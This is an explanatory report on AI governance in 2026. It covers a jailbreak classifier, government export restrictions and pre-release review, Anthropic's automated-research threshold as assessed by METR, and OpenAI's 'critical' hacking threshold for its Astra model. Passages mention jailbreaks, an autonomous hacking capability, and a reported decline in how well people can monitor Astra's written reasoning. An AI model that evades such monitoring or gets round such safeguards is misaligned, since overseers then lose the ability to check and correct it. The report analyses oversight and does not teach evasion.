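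Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. It stops the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, the case for the order looks even weaker.

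The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that officials lifted the controls, but it is not clear whether the classifier or these promises persuaded them. If the classifier did, the government was dealing with a technical fault that Anthropic repaired, but if the promises did, the government used an emergency power to win concessions on other matters.

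Part of the problem was that nobody had agreed beforehand how bad a jailbreak had to be before a government should step in. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily it can be turned into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. Amazon's finding would probably have scored low on the first measure. Governments could use such a scale to agree in advance when to step in, provided that somebody other than the model's developer does the scoring.

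### Licensing by request

The June 2 order asked developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* reports that officials had earlier considered 90 days. The order also stated that it did not authorise any mandatory licence. Ten days later, the government forced two models off the market.

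OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners on June 26, at the government's request, and received clearance for a broad launch on July 8. Adam Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, that a company will hardly feel free to refuse such a request after watching a competitor lose its best product. *The Many Open Questions*, Conner's October 2026 article for Lawfare, adds that outsiders still did not know which models the system covered or who could read its rules.

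Conner's think tank generally opposes the Trump administration, but people with different politics reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the June order as an involuntary approval system from the start. Conner still accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and proposes that Congress create a temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure and a right to go to court. Anthropic also says that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear and fair law.

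Officials finished the framework for voluntary testing around the start of August but did not publish it. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act. In September the two sides agreed on what the government would look for, but on October 30 the government refused to hand over the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the government withheld 30 records, 60 pages in all, including the seven-page framework.

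Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a list of working jailbreaks would help attackers, and a description of the government's tests might too. But attackers would learn little from knowing how long a review takes, which office decides, or how to appeal. The government could publish those rules and keep the technical evidence secret. It could also publish hashes of the evidence, like those Anthropic used in April, so that people could check it later.

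The framework also does not cover the part of the repair window that matters most in the long run, the period after models are released. It applies before release, and one of its clauses exempts open models that their developers have already released, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Chinese companies have little reason to cooperate with it. An American review can delay an American model but cannot stop a similar one from appearing elsewhere a few months later, so software companies still have to make the repairs.

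### Outages and hurried repairs

Repairs carry their own risk, because a patch can break the system it is meant to protect. In November 2026 a series of failures drew attention to this. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, list seven within a week, with the causes that companies and officials gave:

| Date | Organisation | Stated cause |
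|---|---|---|
| November 11 | Microsoft | A hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer |
| November 13 | Federal Aviation Administration | A malfunction in its network |
| November 16 | United Airlines | A system outage |
| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| November 17 | Apple | An internal update |
| November 17 | Marriott | A technical issue |
| November 17 | National Security Agency | Patches for the programming language PHP |

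The aviation failure grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours. The government and most of the companies said there was no evidence that the failures were linked or that hackers had caused them, and Microsoft said its own failure was unrelated to AI.

A cluster like this can happen by chance. Suppose that big organisations suffer an average of two newsworthy outages a week, at random. Any given week then has less than a 0.5% chance of seven or more, but a year has about a one in five chance of including at least one such week. Reporters also look harder for outages once a few have made the news.

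The outage at the National Security Agency (NSA) is the only one with a fairly clear connection to urgent patching. AI had helped people find serious flaws in PHP, which runs websites around the world, and organisations received an alert in October to install patches. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems had then failed to "come back up" as expected. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports that several other sources agreed with him. The NSA mentioned only a temporary problem during "scheduled routine maintenance". Matishak's *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (2026) reports that, a day after the outage, it was still unknown whether AI or people had found the particular flaw. It would therefore be a stretch to attribute the outage to Mythos or Project Glasswing.

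The disruption to the agency's classified network lasted three days. Staff had to arrive at staggered times, but sources told Matishak that national security work continued. Most things were back to normal by November 20, according to *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026). If a foreign government had broken into the network and stolen secrets, the agency could not have taken them back, so it was probably right to patch quickly even at some risk of an outage. Hackers got into an unclassified CIA system the same month, though nobody has said that a missing patch let them in.

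Organisations can often reduce the risk of a bad patch without waiting long. If one with 1,000 servers patches 50 first and watches them for a day, a bad patch will stop only those 50, but the other 950 will remain open to attack for one more day. This is worth the delay when attackers are likely to need weeks to exploit a flaw, but not when they have a model that can do it overnight. As models like Mythos spread, defenders will have less time to test patches and will have to accept more failures from bad ones, or build systems that they can quickly restore when a patch goes wrong.

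## Company thresholds for dangerous AI and outside checks on them

In June 2026, the Commerce Department and Anthropic were still arguing about how serious a jailbreak was after customers had lost access to the models. Companies can settle some of these arguments earlier by agreeing on thresholds for action in advance. Anthropic and OpenAI had both set thresholds for their own models, and in the second half of 2026 each announced that it had reached one. Each company judged for itself whether it had crossed its threshold, so the public had to rely on outside checks to know whether that judgement was sound.

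### The parts of a trigger

American stock exchanges use a simple trigger. If the S&P 500, an index of large companies' share prices, falls 7% below its previous close, the exchanges normally stop trading for 15 minutes. The rule has four parts:

- a measured condition (the 7% fall)
- a judge (the exchanges, which read the fall from public prices)
- a required action (the 15-minute halt)
- a rule for changing the rule (the exchanges need a government regulator's approval)

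Trading stopped this way four times in March 2020, and nobody first had to persuade the exchanges that the fall was serious. Traders can object while the exchanges are drafting such a rule, but they don't yet know whether a future halt will help or hurt them. AI companies are in a similar position before they have built a dangerous model. Once a company has built one, its managers know which product the rule would delay and which competitor would benefit, so they have a strong reason to find the evidence of danger inconclusive.

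The people who draft a trigger know less about the danger than they will later, so they may choose the wrong threshold. Adaptive speed limits avoid this by changing with the evidence, but someone has to decide how much to change them. AI companies also have nothing to measure that is as exact and public as a share price.

| | Anthropic: AI that speeds up AI research | OpenAI: AI that hacks |
|---|---|---|
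| Condition | Progress at double the normal rate, plausibly due in large part to AI | A model that can break into many well-protected systems without human help |
| Judge | The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy | The company's leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
| Required action | Security, monitoring and alignment projects, and a published report | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
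| Exception for competitors | Promises to delay only in certain competitive situations | May relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without similar safeguards |

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, gives two ways to cross the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. For this to count, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would see without much help from AI, automated research must plausibly be a large part of the reason, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

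Doubling the rate means making two years of normal progress in one. Suppose a company normally triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its methods each year, a ninefold gain overall. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so at double the rate the company would make an 81-fold gain in one year.

Anthropic changed this definition twice between February and July 2026. The first wording referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which Anthropic conceded could mean doubling either total progress or researchers' productivity. In April it chose total progress. In July it added that AI does not count if it only offsets a slowdown from other causes. For example, if the pace of progress would have halved without AI but stays at its usual rate with it, Anthropic has not crossed the threshold, even though the pace is double what it would have been.

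Both changes fit the threshold's purpose, which is to detect compounding self-improvement. But Anthropic was still deciding what its commitment meant only months before it announced that it had crossed the threshold.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, and METR has reviewed several of them. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too crude to show much about the level of risk.

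The August report had a different problem. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. At that rate, a year of research falls about 11 days short of two years of normal progress.

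Anthropic's public statement was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2 and the company thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But readers would have learned more from "about two", as METR suggested. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold, which METR described as an early warning.

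METR published its own assessment of the acceleration on the same day, November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks inside the company with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

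On METR's main measure, an index that combines many tests of ability, scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the uncertainty roughly follows a bell curve, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure is above two. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR found an acceleration of only 1.4 when it included other developers' models. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to more complex work. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further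 in the next year.

Cotra, describing her METR colleagues' investigation rather than her own, thought that the threshold "has already been crossed". Mowshowitz (2026) quoted her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and was surprised that so many people found the result surprising. He noted that, based on public models alone, one could still argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from a single jump. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included, and outsiders cannot test those.

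The dispute over 1.97 and 2 shows that Anthropic had set a threshold but had not decided what to do when the measurement was too uncertain to show whether the threshold had been crossed. It could have decided beforehand to act if, for instance, there was a one-in-five chance that it had been. The required actions are mostly precautions that do little harm if they prove unnecessary, so requiring only a low probability makes sense under the earlier rule for weighing delay against mistakes.

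### The announcement of November 10

Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. In an amended filing for its share sale (November 2026), the company said it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

The word "expect" in the policy allows this, and for good reason, since a company that waited until it had clearly measured a runaway acceleration might have little time left to prepare. But outsiders can check an observation more easily than an expectation, and Anthropic did not have to show them the forecast it relied on. Anthropic also had mixed interests in the announcement, because investors may value a company more highly if AI is speeding up its research, but they can also sue over false statements in a securities filing.

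Crossing the threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop training or selling models, and it had introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 the day before. The policy instead lists things to complete:

- ambitious research projects on protecting its systems from the best-equipped attackers
- logs of all critical development work, which AI searches for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models
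- systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, including tests of whether the testing methods work
- internal teams that find more ways around its safeguards than the outside hackers it pays to look for them

Anthropic must also report on its progress and have an outside expert review the report. The last risk report came out in August, so the next is due by February 2027. The policy requires a full external review if a report omits important information and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the research threshold. A literal reader could argue that no existing model qualifies, because Anthropic based its announcement on future models. Anthropic could remove the doubt by committing to the review anyway.

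### Holding back if competitors do not

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was stricter in its older versions, in which Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The May 2025 version allowed Anthropic to release a model that had crossed a threshold only with the required safeguards in place. The third version, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not promise to carry out the industry-wide measures alone.

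Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. If it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will wait until it is at least as careful as they are.

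Neither promise applies to a close race with even one careless competitor. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too, but does not commit to one. In November 2026 it would have been hard to show clearly that no competitor was close, since OpenAI's best models were about as strong as Anthropic's.

Anthropic defends the change with its usual argument against pausing alone, which is that less careful developers would take the lead. It adds that a careful company that paused could no longer do safety research on the best models. A promise that a company will probably break under pressure is also of little use, and it may mislead people about how safe they are. Bostrom's argument about timing supports the first of the two promises, because he favours a leading developer using its lead to take precautions.

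The main objection is that each company decides for itself whether the others are careful enough. OpenAI's framework has a similar exception, so each company could point to the other when it relaxed its own rules. Each might be willing to stop if the other did, yet both might continue because neither can see what the other is doing. Outside evaluators with access to both could solve part of this problem.

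Anthropic also sets a strict condition for its lead, promising to delay only when no competitor will "soon" have a similar model. A company that is four months ahead can pause for one month and still be three months ahead, but Anthropic's promise does not commit it to short pauses like this.

The timing of the rewrite makes the objection more serious. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0* notes that Anthropic dropped its 2023 commitment to pause just as it was struggling to rule out confidently that its models had crossed the research threshold. It also reports that SaferAI, a group that rates such policies, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9. Anthropic's reasons may be sincere, but a commitment only weakly constrains a company that can loosen it shortly before it would apply.

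Anthropic's board must approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. This process is better than leaving changes to the chief executive. A stronger rule would delay any loosening for six months, or apply the looser rules only to models whose training had not begun.

### OpenAI and the "critical" threshold

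On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. "Critical" is the top level of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026). A model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on difficult targets given only a general goal.

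OpenAI isolated Astra's test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights and monitored every run in which it acted as an agent. It halted any work on Astra that did not meet these controls. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, OpenAI cited both the evidence about Astra and the attack on Hugging Face as reasons for strengthening its safeguards. The attack would have been a good reason to slow down even without the trigger, so it is hard to tell how much the trigger achieved by itself.

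Bilge (2026) reports in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* that OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. Bilge, who works for ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, reads OpenAI's framework as requiring a halt to development at the critical level. The framework requires the halt only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a "critical" standard. OpenAI writes that standard, so it has a large say in when the halt ends.

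By September 1 OpenAI had done more tests, and it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold, the first to do so, and needed stronger safeguards. It released the model that month as GPT-6 Astra. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and the core of an operating system and built working attacks on them.

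This kind of evidence is much easier to check than an estimate of how fast research is going, because an attack either works or fails. OpenAI also acted before it had proof, which is appropriate for a danger that may appear during testing. Less than two months passed between the first warning and the release.

It is harder to judge whether the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI had said in August that it was expanding its monitoring of the reasoning that models write down as they work. But InfoQ notes that OpenAI reported a substantial decline in how well people could monitor Astra's reasoning. Other safeguards may have made up for this, but the decline weakened one that OpenAI had said it would rely on more.

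Sam Altman told Axios (*Sam Altman's sobering siren*) that he suspected OpenAI would from then on "be paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety". That same week, he told customers that Astra might be the first model to invent new things that mattered. He may have meant both statements, but they were also good publicity, as was Anthropic's warning about Mythos.

### Did OpenAI close the team that judged the threshold?

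In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dismantled its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models had reached dangerous thresholds. People familiar with the move said OpenAI had assigned senior researchers to other teams. OpenAI denied dismantling the team.

The two accounts may differ partly over what counts as closing a team, because the same people could continue the same assessments from different departments, though perhaps with less influence. Frimpong (2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* and argues that oversight can formally remain in place at a company but lose authority as deadlines shorten. Frimpong worked from public documents and reports, which can suggest such a pattern but seldom show who overruled whom.

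About two weeks after the Financial Times report, OpenAI classified Astra as critical, the less convenient result for a company about to launch it. So somebody was still making the assessment and could reach an unwelcome conclusion. OpenAI could remove most of the remaining doubt by saying who now makes the assessment and whether that person can delay a launch.

### Who pays, who edits and who may talk

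METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it used free tokens, the units companies use to bill for model use. METR has also received access and tokens from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. So it depends on the companies more for access than for money, and a company could punish a critical report by ending that access.

So far the record is encouraging. Five months after METR criticised Anthropic's February report, Anthropic gave METR more access. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that six METR staff received company equipment and office space. Working closely with people can make a reviewer more sympathetic to them, but METR still published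 a finding which Anthropic's public report had understated.

Anthropic's control over what METR could publish differed from one review to the next:

| Published in 2026 | What METR reviewed | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| September 22 | Claude Opus 5.5 before its release | Could review and edit METR's summary, which METR then approved |
| October 20 | The August risk report on misaligned AI | Could veto the review or redact any of it, but did neither |
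| November 5 | The acceleration of research | Could redact any information that was not public, and redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR (2026) explains the terms of the September review, and *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) explains those of the October review. The terms improved in November because METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose where Anthropic's redactions mattered. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

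Anthropic says it redacted the details because they could help competitors. That is a safety concern as well as a business one, since a description of how to speed up AI research could speed it up elsewhere. But with the details redacted, the public has to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR says has several plausible interpretations. Having someone else review the evidence too could help without making it public. Mowshowitz, for example, supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic's full evidence.

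Reviewers also need company staff to talk to them. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the problem, as it was explained to him, was the way he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job.

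Outsiders cannot decide between these accounts without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. A company has to protect some secrets even from its reviewers. But the three wrote that they feared the way OpenAI communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI was right about the rules. Employees who are unsure what they may tell a reviewer will probably say less. Companies and reviewers could prevent much of this by agreeing in writing, before a review starts, on what staff may discuss.

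### What three state laws require

Companies made the commitments described so far voluntarily, but California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that makes some of them compulsory for large developers of frontier models.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A company that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it can still loosen a threshold without anyone else's consent.

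New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. A first violation carries a fine of up to $1 million. That is small for companies of this size, so the law will work mainly through publicity and the fear of further legal trouble.

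Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and is broadly similar, but it also requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. At the recent pace of progress, the first auditors may examine very different systems from those legislators had in mind.

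The three laws let companies choose their own thresholds and decide what to do when a model reaches one. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its policy could therefore approve a weak policy. An auditor who can read the private risk reports could also notice, for example, when a company says publicly that a model has not yet reached a threshold but says internally that it plausibly has.

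California's law also protects whistleblowers who are responsible for managing critical safety risks and report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to act. The law does not list outside evaluators such as METR, so an employee who takes the same concern to METR may have to rely on the company's own rules for protection.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to support independent assessments and to strengthen the public bodies that test models before release. If the law gave public testers a right of access, they would not need a company's permission. They would still depend on the government that employs them, and the order of June 12 showed that the government can also make urgent claims without publishing its evidence.
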